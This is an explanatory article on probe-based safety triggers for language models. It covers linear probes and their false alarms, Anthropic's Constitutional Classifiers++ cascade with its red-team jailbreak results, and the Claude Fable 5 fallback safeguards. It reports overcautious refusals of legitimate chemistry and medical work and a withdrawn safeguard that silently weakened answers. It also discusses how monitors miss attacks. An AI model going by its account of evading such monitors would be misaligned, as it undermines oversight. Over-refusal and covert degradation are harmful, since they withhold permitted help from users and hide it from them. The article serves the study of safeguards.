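# Automatic interventions triggered by interpretability readings: cases, failures and safeguards

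## How an internal reading becomes an automatic action

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a trained AI model between its input and its output. They measure an internal quantity, work out what it seems to represent, and name it. Some developers now use such measurements to trigger actions automatically. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes small detectors that read the internal state of Google's Gemini model as it processes a prompt, and score the prompt for signs of a cyberattack. If the score passes a limit, the system can launch a countermeasure instead of giving the ordinary answer, without needing a person's approval.

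An arrangement like this is a closed loop, in which a measurement triggers an action with no human decision in between. A thermostat works this way. If it is mounted above a radiator, it measures the temperature there correctly but leaves the rest of the house cold. A detector inside a language model can fail in the same way, by accurately measuring something other than what its label says.

### Activations, probes and features

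A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each layer of the model computes a new list of numbers for every token. A mid-sized model has a few dozen layers, and each list usually contains a few thousand numbers, called activations. The list for one token at one layer is a vector, written h. A single entry in h rarely means much by itself, because it contributes to many unrelated concepts, each of which is spread over many entries.

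A probe is a small classifier that predicts a label from h. The simplest kind is linear. It multiplies each entry of h by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w is the list of weights and b the constant. To train a "harmful request" probe, a developer collects prompts, labels each one 1 for harmful or 0 for harmless, runs them through the model and saves the activations from one layer. An optimiser then adjusts w and b to reduce the cross-entropy, a penalty that is small when harmful prompts score near 1 and harmless ones near 0, and grows steeply when the probe is confidently wrong. Training the probe doesn't change the language model. A prompt of 500 tokens yields 500 vectors, so the probe also needs a rule for combining them, the simplest being to average them.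 The weights w can be pictured as an arrow in the space of possible activations, and w·h measures how far h reaches along it. Some researchers skip the training and use the arrow from the average harmless activation to the average harmful one.

Probes take almost no extra compute to run, because the model has to compute its activations anyway. In 2025, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues at the research programme LASR Labs built probes that detect "high-stakes" conversations in Llama-3.3-70B, and estimated that they use about a million times less compute than language-model monitors. They also found that a probe's score p is a poor estimate of probability, because their probes consistently scored the stakes too low. A score of 0.95 ranks above a score of 0.90, but it's unwise to infer much more from it.

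A sparse autoencoder supplies a different sort of reading. It is a small network that learns to rewrite h as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a dictionary of many thousands. Training uses no labels, so a researcher or another language model names a feature afterwards by looking at the texts that activate it. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats the dictionary as a set of linear probes whose labels nobody knows yet.

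An attribution graph estimates which features influenced other features and the output on one particular input. *Circuit Tracing*, the 2025 work that introduced the method, builds the graph on a "replacement model", which imitates parts of the real model in a more readable form. The graph is therefore an approximation, and Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says such graphs only partially reveal the steps behind an output.

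### Reading, label, trigger, intervention

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), sketches a loop that runs while a model writes. The system splits the model's activations into features and estimates which features influence which others. A separate model inspects the resulting graph. If features labelled as relating to explosives are driving the next words, the system pauses the output without waiting for a reviewer, then records the graph and calls one.

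An automatic intervention loop has four parts. The reading is the number or graph that the tool produces. The label is the name people have given that reading, for example "explosives". The trigger is the rule, usually a threshold, that turns the reading into an action. The intervention is that action.

Readings tend to fail without an obvious sign. A probe given inputs unlike its training data still returns a normal-looking number between 0 and 1. Barez and colleagues similarly point out that steering vectors, directions that a system adds to the activations to change behaviour, raise no error when they stop working.

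A probe's label is a guess based on examples, so a probe labelled "harmful" may instead detect something that happened to accompany harm in its training prompts. Measuring its accuracy on similar prompts will not reveal this.

A trigger can fail even when the reading ranks cases in roughly the right order. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, trained probes for five open models on ordinary harmful and harmless prompts and set each threshold to catch about 95% of the harmful ones. Schwarz then applied the same probes and thresholds to 70 pairs of requests, each with one harmful and one legitimate request on the same topic. The harmful request outscored its partner in 83% to 93% of pairs, depending on the model. But legitimate requests on dangerous topics also scored above the threshold, and for a variant of Llama 3.1 8B the probe blocked 69 of the 70 legitimate requests. When Schwarz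 trained probes on matched pairs instead, they could tell harmful requests from legitimate ones in all three models tested that way, which shows that the activations already contained the information.

The effect of an automatic action can depend on its strength. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) amplified a feature associated with hair. The model wrote a coherent sentence about a girl's hair at a well-chosen strength, but wrote "hair" over and over at a higher one.

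### Three claims that one score can seem to support

Suppose a probe named "harmful intent" scores a request 0.95. An engineer might conclude that the activations contain information about intent (decodability), that the model uses that information to compose its answer (use), or that pushing the activations back along the probe's direction would make the answer safer (control). These are separate claims, and evidence for decodability is by far the easiest to get.

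An invented model shows how a probe can classify requests accurately without using the information that determines the model's refusals. The model's activations have two entries. The first is 1 when the text is full of chemistry vocabulary and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 when the request is meant to hurt someone and 0 otherwise. The model declines a request when the second entry is 1, whatever the first entry is. A developer trains the probe on 500 requests for help with poisons and 500 requests about cooking and travel. Every harmful example has h = (1, 1) and every harmless one has h = (0, 0), so the two entries are always equal in the training data. If training produces w = (6, 0) and b = −3, the probe uses only the first entry. Harmful examples score sigmoid(3) = 0.95, harmless ones score sigmoid(−3) = 0.05, and the probe classifies new examples of the same kind without error.

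A pharmacist now asks which medicines are dangerous together, a request represented as (1, 0) that scores 0.95. Someone who wants help stalking a former partner sends a request represented as (0, 1), which scores 0.05. Decodability held on the developer's test set. Use fails because deleting the first entry doesn't change which requests the model declines. Control also fails, because automatically pushing against the first entry would remove the chemistry from the pharmacist's answer and do nothing about the stalker.

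Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes that exceeded 98% accuracy on prompts from the datasets used to train them. A naive Bayes classifier, which does little more than count words and short phrases, mostly exceeded 95% on the same datasets. When the researchers replaced the harmful content of the prompts but kept the grammar, for example by changing a question about making a bomb to one about making bread, the probes still marked 63% to 92% of them as malicious. The probes also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions containing alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). In work by McKenzie and colleagues, a probe rated a sentence about taking a food delivery via the emergency exit as high-stakes.

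In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) studied similar probes for requests about chemical and biological weapons. They found that the probes also fire on harmless expert conversations that use the same terminology, and that adding more harmless technical text to the training data had not fixed this. They attribute the problem to the rule for combining token scores, which lets a few high-scoring words determine the result for a whole exchange. Their alternative requires consistent evidence from several stretches of text, and at a false positive rate of 1% it raised detection by 35.55% relative to strong baselines.

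### How researchers test the claims

A probe with enough adjustable weights can learn almost any labelling, whether or not the model represents it. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed training the same probe on a meaningless control task for comparison. The real task was to name each word's part of speech. In the control task, every word in the vocabulary had a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could succeed only by memorising words. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. With activations from ELMo, a language model of the time, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A more complex probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes were almost equally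 accurate on the real task, but the complex probe's accuracy is very weak evidence about what ELMo represents.

The chemistry probe would pass a random-label test, though, because with two weights it can't memorise random labels on a thousand requests, and the vocabulary signal is present in the activations. A test set in which chemistry and harm don't always occur together, like Schwarz's pairs, would show that the probe detects chemistry vocabulary rather than harm.

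The usual way to test whether a model uses a piece of information is to remove it and see what changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this in *Amnesic Probing* with BERT, another early language model. They trained a probe for a property, deleted the directions it used from the activations, and repeated this with new probes until no linear probe could do better than guessing the most common answer. Then they had BERT predict words from the edited activations. Removing coarse part-of-speech information cut its accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while deleting the same number of random directions cut it only to 89.7%. Removing information about where phrases begin did not reduce accuracy (94.0% before, 94.2% after), although a probe could identify those boundaries in the original activations 85% of the time. Across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy had no detectable correlation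 with how much BERT relied on the property.

Many researchers delete only one direction, rather than deleting directions repeatedly as Elazar and colleagues did. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, shows why a single deletion cannot establish whether a model uses the information. If the activations hold the same fact twice, h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy, then after that copy is deleted a new probe can read the second with no loss of accuracy. In small models trained on tasks such as counting brackets, a refitted probe recovered its original accuracy in every case Jiang checked. Repeated deletion showed that the models relied on seemingly unused representations for most of the task. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports that nesting depth stays readable, while deleting the probe's directions for it barely changes behaviour.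 A null result of this kind needs Jiang's refit before it counts as evidence of non-use. Repeated deletion can also remove neighbouring information along with the target, and *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) proposes more precise methods.

The most direct way to test whether an internal representation controls the output is to change the activations and see how the output changes. Researchers either add a multiple of a direction, h + αv, or copy part of h from a run on a different input, which is called activation patching. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) applies patching to image models that count objects. In the final layer, a probe easily reads the count from tokens that no longer affect the answer, while in the middle layers, patching flips the answer even though probes recover little there. Arad and colleagues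 found a feature that responds strongly to the word "primary" but has no useful effect on what the model writes. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school". Features that detect something in the input were seldom the ones that shape the output. Jiang cites a related 2023 result from Hase and colleagues, who found that causal tracing, a method for locating the parts of a model that retrieve a fact, does not predict which layer is best to edit.

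If a closed loop uses a probe to choose which features to change and then checks the result with the same probe, it can record a success even though the model's answers barely change. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split a truthfulness probe for the model Gemma-2-9B into sparse-autoencoder features. They then deleted groups of features while the model, under instructions to deceive, judged statements true or false. Deleting features that ranked high both for the probe and for the model's answer changed 13% to 27% of answers. Deleting features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6% of answers, compared with 1% for random features, yet it moved the probe's score the most. Even the deletions that changed more answers did not make the model honest. Of 800 answers, 86 switched from true to false and only 4 switched the other way, and accuracy did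 not improve.

How much of this evidence a loop needs depends on what it does. Barez and colleagues defend probes as alarms, citing 2024 work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a simple linear detector almost perfectly identified the inputs that triggered a hidden behaviour planted in a model. Barez and colleagues argue that the information just has to be present for detection. That seems right for a system that only alerts or blocks, provided the correlation holds on live traffic. A system that steers needs evidence of control, which probe accuracy does not provide.

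### Why most alarms are false

Even a good detector can raise mostly false alarms when its target is rare. If 1 in 10,000 of a service's 1,000,000 sessions is harmful, there are 100 harmful sessions and 999,900 harmless ones. A detector that catches 93% of the harmful sessions and fires on 1% of the harmless ones raises 93 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct.

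In general, if r is the share of sessions that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, then

share of alarms that are right = r·d / (r·d + (1 − r)·f)

The rates in the example are not pessimistic. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) reports a probe that detected 93.1% of harmful chunks in records of AI agents at work, with its threshold set to flag up to 5% of harmless validation records. McKenzie and colleagues' probes caught about 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false positive rate. Chunks, records and sessions are different units, so the borrowed rates in the table only show the scale.

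| Detection rate | False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 93% | 5% | 93 | 49,995 | 0.19% |
| 43% | 1% | 43 | 9,999 | 0.43% |
| 93% | 1% | 93 | 9,999 | 0.92% |
| 100% | 1% | 100 | 9,999 | 0.99% |
| 93% | 0.01% | 93 | 100 | 48% |

The false positive rate matters far more than the detection rate, so even perfect detection hardly helps. Low false positive rates are also hard to measure. XSTest, a common test set, contains 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous. A probe that blocks none of them could still have an actual false positive rate of about 1.2%, by the usual 95% confidence bound, which would mean about 12,000 false alarms in a million sessions. If the probe responds to vocabulary, those false alarms will repeatedly affect the same chemists, nurses and security engineers.

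Designers can have a slower, more accurate detector check each alarm (a cascade), or act only when several detectors agree. Both measures help only to the extent that the detectors make different mistakes.

### What a false alarm costs

With a 93% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate, the loop acts on about 108 harmless sessions for every harmful one it catches. Whether that ratio is acceptable depends on what action the loop takes.

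If the action is an alert to a human reviewer, a harmless user notices nothing, but the reviewer has to check it. Reviewing 10,092 alerts at five minutes each takes about 840 hours and turns up 93 real cases. A wrong alert does no lasting damage unless reviewers get used to dismissing alerts. A reroute sends the request to another model, often a weaker or more restricted one. The user then gets a poorer or slower answer, but can complain or go elsewhere if the service discloses the switch.

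Steering the model's answer without telling the user can easily be worse than refusing, even though it seems gentler. The pharmacist receives a fluent answer with the important part missing and has no reason to doubt it. Because nobody complains, the operator also loses the easiest way to learn how often the trigger misfires, and has to audit sessions to find its mistakes. A training update does the most widespread damage, since a false reading then changes the model for everyone who uses it afterwards.

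A shutdown is at least visible. The harm it does depends on when it happens. Ending a chat makes someone retype a question, but stopping an agent halfway through moving a company's records between databases can leave both copies incomplete, and restarting the agent does not repair them.

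## Constitutional Classifiers++: a probe that decides what gets a second look

A false alarm does less damage if it triggers only a second check. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the design and testing of a safeguard that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built on this principle. A linear probe scores every exchange between a user and Claude. When the score passes a threshold, a separate language model also scores the exchange, and the system refuses if the two scores together are high enough. The aim is to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give help its developer wants to withhold, in this case help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

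Anthropic's earlier system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier to check each prompt and another to check each answer, with no probe. To train the classifiers, its developers wrote a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what Claude may help with, and used language models to generate conversations from it. According to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the system increased computation by 23.7%.

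### One classifier for the whole exchange

Some answers look harmless when read without the question, so Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier, fine-tuned from the small model Claude Haiku 3.5. It scores the prompt, then scores the conversation again after each batch of tokens Claude writes.

To compare the designs, Anthropic offered bounties to red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. Each looked for a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight questions about such weapons. Language models graded the answers against a list of key points, and an answer counted as a success if it earned at least half the score of a model without safeguards. A "high-risk vulnerability" was an attack that succeeded on more than five of the eight questions. Red-teamers found 13 of these in 695,000 queries to the earlier design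 and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. The rate fell from 0.019 to 0.009 per thousand queries, but the exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the earlier design.

### A cheap classifier in front of an expensive one

The researchers next put a classifier that used about a third as much compute in front of the main one, which they now fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The first classifier could only escalate an exchange to the main one, never refuse it, so they could set its threshold low. At the threshold they chose, it flagged the vast majority of examples from past red-teaming and escalated about 10% of traffic.

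Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 forerunner of this work, give a formula for what such a cascade costs:

total cost = c₁ + f·c₂

Here c₁ and c₂ are the compute needed to run each stage on one exchange, and f is the fraction of harmless traffic that reaches stage two. With c₂ = 1, c₁ = 1/3 and f = 0.1, the total is 0.43, and stage one accounts for 77% of it. The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, although the newer second-stage model alone cut compute threefold. Red-teamers found five vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, about the same rate as before.

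Since most of the remaining cost lay in stage one, the obvious next step was a first stage that cost almost nothing.

### How the probe scores a conversation

For each token t, the probe joins the activations from every layer of Claude into one long vector h_t. Its score is z_t = w·h_t + b, which a sigmoid would turn into a value between 0 and 1. Computing this score takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, compared with about 8 billion for a separate model with 4 billion parameters.

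The probe has to score an answer while Claude is still writing it, and one odd token could end a harmless conversation. During training, the researchers therefore averaged the scores over a window of 16 tokens:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−15}) / 16

Suppose one token scores +8 and the 15 before it score −4. The sigmoid of the single token's score is 0.9997, but the average of all 16 scores is −3.25, which gives a sigmoid of 0.04. In use, the system keeps an exponential moving average instead, m_t = α·z_t + (1 − α)·m_{t−1}, which requires storing only one number between tokens. Both kinds of smoothing remove isolated spikes, but they don't help the pharmacist whose whole conversation is about drug interactions, because every window is full of chemistry.

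Training raises another difficulty. Each example has one label for the whole exchange, y = 1 for harmful and y = 0 for harmless, but a harmful exchange may begin with several harmless paragraphs. An ordinary loss would penalise the probe for scoring those paragraphs low. Cunningham and colleagues weight the loss at each token by a softmax, a function that turns a list of scores into shares adding up to 1 and gives most of the total to the highest scores:

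loss = Σ_t a_t · CE(y, sigmoid(z̄_t)), where a_t = exp(z̄_t/τ) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s/τ)

CE is the cross-entropy penalty, and τ, which the researchers set to 1, controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. Smoothed scores of −3, −3 and +3 at three points in an exchange illustrate the effect.

| True label | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | 2.05 | 0.06 |
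| Harmless | 1.05 | 3.03 |

Training barely penalizes the probe for low scores early in a harmful exchange, but if the exchange is harmless, the penalty for the one confident mistake is nearly three times what it would be with equal weights. This weighting suits a system in which a single flag can cut off everything that follows.

The loss still doesn't specify which part of an exchange predicts the label, so the probe has to learn this from the training data. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* describes a probe trained on where in an interaction the harm occurs, which should limit the parts it can learn to rely on. The labels for Claude's probe came from another Constitutional Classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4, so the probe learned to reproduce how that classifier labels text.

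### Testing the probe and adding the second score

The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 stored red-teaming exchanges from people whose attacks they had not used for training. They set every classifier's threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe when it used all layers. It did better than the low-compute first-stage classifier and almost as well as the one based on Haiku 4.5. Removing the smoothing, the softmax weighting or some of the layers made it worse. An attack counted as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point, even late in a harmful answer, so these success rates may be too low.

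The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did. This would be expected if the probe relied partly on subject matter, but it doesn't establish that as the cause.

Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku-based classifier worked better than using either alone. Their rankings of the attacks differed more than those of the two external classifiers, so they could correct some of each other's mistakes. The researchers chose the best weights and measured the result on the same data, which inflates the result, but equal weights did nearly as well.

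The final system uses the probe as stage one and, for escalated exchanges, computes

z_final = 0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_classifier

Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on production traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. This was a shadow deployment, so the system scored the traffic without controlling the answers. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal.

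With a first stage that uses almost no computation, the compute formula gives 0.055 instead of 0.43, which matches the eightfold reduction that the researchers report over the earlier cascade. Multiplying by the earlier factor of 5.4 gives the headline reduction of about 40-fold relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most computation of the four designs. Compared with the original pair of classifiers, the reduction is about 29-fold, and part of it comes from the newer second-stage model. Anthropic estimates that the safeguard would add roughly 1% to the computation needed to serve Claude Opus 4. The company later put a cascade of this kind in front of Claude Fable 5, and Google has tested one for Gemini.

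### What a refusal rate of 0.05% means

Anthropic's summary describes the 0.05% figure as a refusal rate "on harmless queries". Cunningham and colleagues define it as the proportion of all queries that were refused, which includes correct refusals. Calculating a false positive rate would require knowing which queries were harmless.

The refusal rate limits how high the false positive rate can be. The system refuses 500 of every million queries, so even if every refusal were a mistake, it would refuse only about 0.05% of harmless queries. But we can't infer much from the refusal rate about how many refusals are correct. If only 100 of the million queries are harmful, as in the earlier example, at least 400 of the 500 refusals are wrong. If those 400 all fall on chemists and biologists who send 1% of the queries, the system refuses about 4% of their harmless queries.

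A per-query false-alarm rate also understates the chance of a false alarm over a long task. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, notes that if each of n steps has an independent chance p of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 5% per step, the chance over ten steps is 40%. At 0.05% per query, the chance over a session of 100 queries is about 5%. This chance would be lower if false alarms cluster in the same sessions.

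The size of the improvement over earlier systems depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38% refusal rate. In the new paper's own comparison, the researchers' implementation of the old design refused 0.073% of production traffic, which makes the drop closer to a third. The exchange classifier (0.038%) and the first cascade (0.036%) both refused less than the final system, though the final system saves a great deal of computation.

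### What 1,700 hours of attack measured

Red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts on the final system over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. A universal jailbreak here means a strategy that gets the model to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

One success in 198,000 attempts is a rate of 0.005 per thousand, the lowest of the four designs. With only one success, the estimate is imprecise. If successes occur at random, the usual 95% interval runs up to about 0.028 per thousand, above the 0.019 measured for the original design. The campaigns also differed, because Anthropic had replaced four of the eight questions, changed the bounties and given red-teamers practice questions, which probably made their job easier. The evidence favours the new system, but the size of the improvement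 is uncertain.

The test also covers only one kind of failure. According to Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, a jailbreak led the US government to suspend Anthropic's most advanced models in June 2026, and Anthropic described it as potentially "narrow, non-universal". In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

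Even perfect resistance to attack would not show that the probe detects intent. A first stage that escalated every conversation about chemistry could resist attack very well, because stage two would examine all of them. The probe's training labels describe the content of an exchange, not the user's purpose. United Nations University's *From catching bad words to understanding bad intent* still presents the system as a step towards understanding what users mean, and Anthropic compares the probe's signal to "gut intuitions". Gao adds a mathematical limit: because a model computes its activations from the text it receives, they can make information in that text easier for a small classifier to use, but they can't add information about the user's plans.

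A test on matched pairs like Schwarz's would be better evidence about intent, but Cunningham and colleagues don't report one. The simpler probes that Wang and colleagues studied lost 15 to 99 percentage points of accuracy on datasets unlike their training data, so good results on familiar attacks are weak evidence here.

### Does an unfaithful probe matter at stage one?

The argument for the cascade is that the probe's false alarms hardly matter. Out of a million exchanges, the probe escalates 55,000 and the system refuses about 500, so more than 99% of escalations lead only to some extra computation and perhaps a short delay. OpenAI's safeguards for an earlier product openly rely on the same argument. *ChatGPT agent*, a safety report from July 2025, describes a text classifier that detects only whether content concerns biology and a reasoning model that then assesses whether it is dangerous,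 so the first classifier doesn't need to recognise harm.

Misses are different, because stage two never receives them. If stage one catches a share d₁ of harmful exchanges, and stage two catches a share d₂ of those, then

detection rate of the cascade = d₁ × d₂

If the first stage has a detection rate of d₁ = 0.95 and the second has d₂ = 0.90, the cascade catches 85.5%. A perfect second stage would raise that only to 95%. OpenAI published detection rates of 0.960 and 0.838 for its two stages, which multiply to 0.80. That product is only an illustration, because the rates come from different test sets and the first is for biology in general.

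Anthropic's final system doesn't multiply the rates in this way, because the probe's score also counts towards the final decision. The invented figures below show the difference this makes. The system escalates an exchange if the probe's score is above −2 and refuses if the final score is above 0.

| Exchanges | Probe score | Classifier score | Verdict from classifier alone | Combined score | Combined verdict |
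| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 800 harmful | +3 | +2 | refuse | +2.55 | refuse |
| 95 harmful | +3 | −1 | allow | +1.20 | refuse |
| 50 harmful | −1 | +3 | refuse | +0.80 | refuse |
| 5 harmful | −1 | +1 | refuse | −0.10 | allow |
| 50 harmful | −3 | never run | allow | none | allow |
| Harmless chemistry | +3 | −1 | allow | +1.20 | refuse |

Combining the scores raises detection from 855 to 945 of the 1,000 harmful exchanges. Detection still can't exceed 950, because the probe doesn't send the other 50 to the classifier. If the classifier had scored those 50 at +4, their combined score would have been +0.15, enough for a refusal.

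The classifier alone would have cleared the harmless chemistry questions, but the probe's high score now gets them refused. Raising the refusal threshold to 1.2 would let them through but cut detections to 800, fewer than the classifier gets alone. The combined score did better in Anthropic's measurements than in this example, stopping more attacks at the same refusal rate on WildChat. Still, the claim that a false alarm at stage one just adds computation is true only if stage two decides alone, not if the probe makes up 55% of the final score.

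Misses at stage one are also hard to count. Medical researchers call this problem partial verification bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that if doctors do the definitive test only on patients with a positive scan, the scan seems to miss fewer cases than it does. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives a hypothetical example. Of 100 patients with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of them have cancer. Of 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy and 5 of them have cancer. Among the patients with biopsies, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. If those patients are typical of their groups, the scan caught only about 57% of the cancers among all 500 patients.

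An operator who reviews only escalated exchanges can't see what the probe missed. Sending a random sample of the remaining traffic to stage two could reveal some misses, but harmful exchanges are too rare for a small sample to include many. With 100 harmful queries in a million and a probe that misses 5% of them, a 1% sample would include a missed case about once in every 20 million queries. Testing the probe on stored attacks would reveal misses much sooner, but only for attacks that resemble the stored ones.

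## Claude Fable 5: blocked, rerouted and silently weakened answers

Anthropic deployed a cascade like this one publicly on June 9, 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5. The model has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which at first only vetted partners could use, but it runs behind extra safeguards. When one fires, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety disclosure for both models, describes these safeguards and reports how often they fired in several tests. The first version also described a safeguard that weakened some answers without telling the user. Anthropic withdrew that safeguard within days and revised the card on June 11.

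### Which triggers read activations

Anthropic has confirmed using an activation probe only for cybersecurity. The probe screens all of Fable 5's traffic, and its result is used again alongside that of a second-stage classifier, as in Constitutional Classifiers++. The probe works with only one model. When Anthropic offered bounties for breaking similar safeguards on Opus 4.8, it reused the classifier but trained a new probe on the same data.

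Anthropic describes the safeguards for biology and chemistry, frontier AI development, and distillation (training a rival model on Claude's outputs) only as "classifiers". That word doesn't show whether they include a probe, because Anthropic also uses it for the cyber safeguard, which is a confirmed closed loop from activations to action. The other safeguards also trigger automatically but may read only text.

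When a trigger fires in Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 takes over and the app tells the user. In the API, which other companies' software uses to call the model, the system blocks the request and returns the category of reason for the block, unless the developer has opted into an automatic switch.

### How often the safeguards fired

The figure for ordinary sessions comes from the launch announcement, where Anthropic says it tuned the safeguards conservatively and expected them to catch some harmless requests. The other figures come from the system card.

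| What Anthropic counted | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary sessions | safeguards triggered in under 5% |
| Trials on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of coding tasks | 20.9% fell back to Opus 4.8 |
| Transcripts from an audit that tried to elicit misuse | over half fell back |
| Episodes of ExploitBench, a test of writing software exploits | 407 of 410 flagged |

The rates rise in the right order. But a safeguard that fires in close to 5% of sessions must be firing mostly on harmless work, unless harmful sessions are far more common than in the earlier base-rate example.

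The average also hides which users are affected most. Terminal-Bench doesn't test misuse, but one trial in five switched from Fable 5 to another model partway through. Fable 5 scored 84.3% on it, against 88.0% for Mythos 5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8. If the trials without a fallback averaged 88%, the 93 trials with one averaged about 70%, well below Opus 4.8's overall score. The flagged tasks may be harder, or switching models partway may itself lower scores, and with so few trials some of the gap could be chance. On SWE-bench Pro, which tests fixing software bugs, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 scored almost the same.

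### A flag after 27 turns

ExploitBench gives an agent a flawed version of V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and asks it to turn the flaw into a working attack. The agent has up to 300 turns, and in each one it acts and sees the result. Anthropic ran 41 flaws five times under each of two conditions, for a total of 410 episodes. The safeguards flagged all but three episodes, after an average of 27 turns.

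Counting flagged episodes is a generous way to score a trigger, because a long episode gives it many chances. Imagine a trigger that has a 1 in 27 chance of firing on any given turn, regardless of what the agent is doing. It would also take 27 turns on average, and it would miss only about 1 in 80,000 episodes that ran to full length. So a near-perfect count is compatible with a detector that is weak on each turn. (The real safeguards missed more episodes than this imaginary one would, so their chances of firing can't have been equal throughout. Some episodes may also have ended early.)

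The delay may be reasonable, because an agent writing an exploit begins by reading code, compiling it and running tests, and a trigger that fired on those steps would fire on most programmers. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 made no progress in a set of cyber tests where its safeguards blocked outright instead of switching models, which suggests that the flags tend to come before the valuable part of the attack. The average can't confirm this, because half the flags could have come at turn 5 and the rest around turn 50. It would be more useful to know how much of the attack the agent had finished when the flag came, but Anthropic doesn't report this for these episodes.

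How much the delay matters depends on the action. Refusing turn 28 is a good response if the danger lies in the finished exploit, but it does nothing about turns 1 to 27. Any changes the agent has already made to real systems remain. Harmless users also accumulate false alarms over long sessions, as Gao calculated.

### Answers weakened without notice

At launch, the safeguard on frontier AI development was designed to make Fable 5 itself less effective, without the user seeing this, instead of handing requests to Opus 4.8. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) preserves the card's original wording. Anthropic wanted to limit Fable 5's help with work such as building the systems that train large models or designing chips for them. The system could alter the prompt, add steering vectors to the activations, or apply parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which changes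 a model's behaviour by training a small number of weights.

Anthropic listed these as examples of methods without specifying which ones it had switched on or what input the trigger used. Fable 5 may therefore have briefly run a loop in which a probe silently steered the model, but the disclosed facts establish only that an automatic judgement about a request led to a hidden change in the answer.

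Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Within those organisations, the share of requests affected would be much higher. If they sent 0.1% of all traffic, the safeguard would weaken about 30% of their requests. If they were heavy users who sent 1%, it would weaken about 3%.

The case for some restriction was that Fable 5 could speed up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, and Anthropic argued that an automatic safeguard would stop the model from helping the developers most willing to ignore those terms. Anthropic also admitted it was unsure how severe the risk was.

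Objections came within hours, some from people who usually side with Anthropic. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports several. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to a research tool underhandedly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, joked that the model would go "a bit dumb" on the AI part of Alzheimer's research.

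Howard's complaint and most of Ball's apply equally to a visible restriction, while Neyshabur's is about false positives. The card described a narrow target that should have excluded medical research, but a medical researcher had no way to check whether it did.

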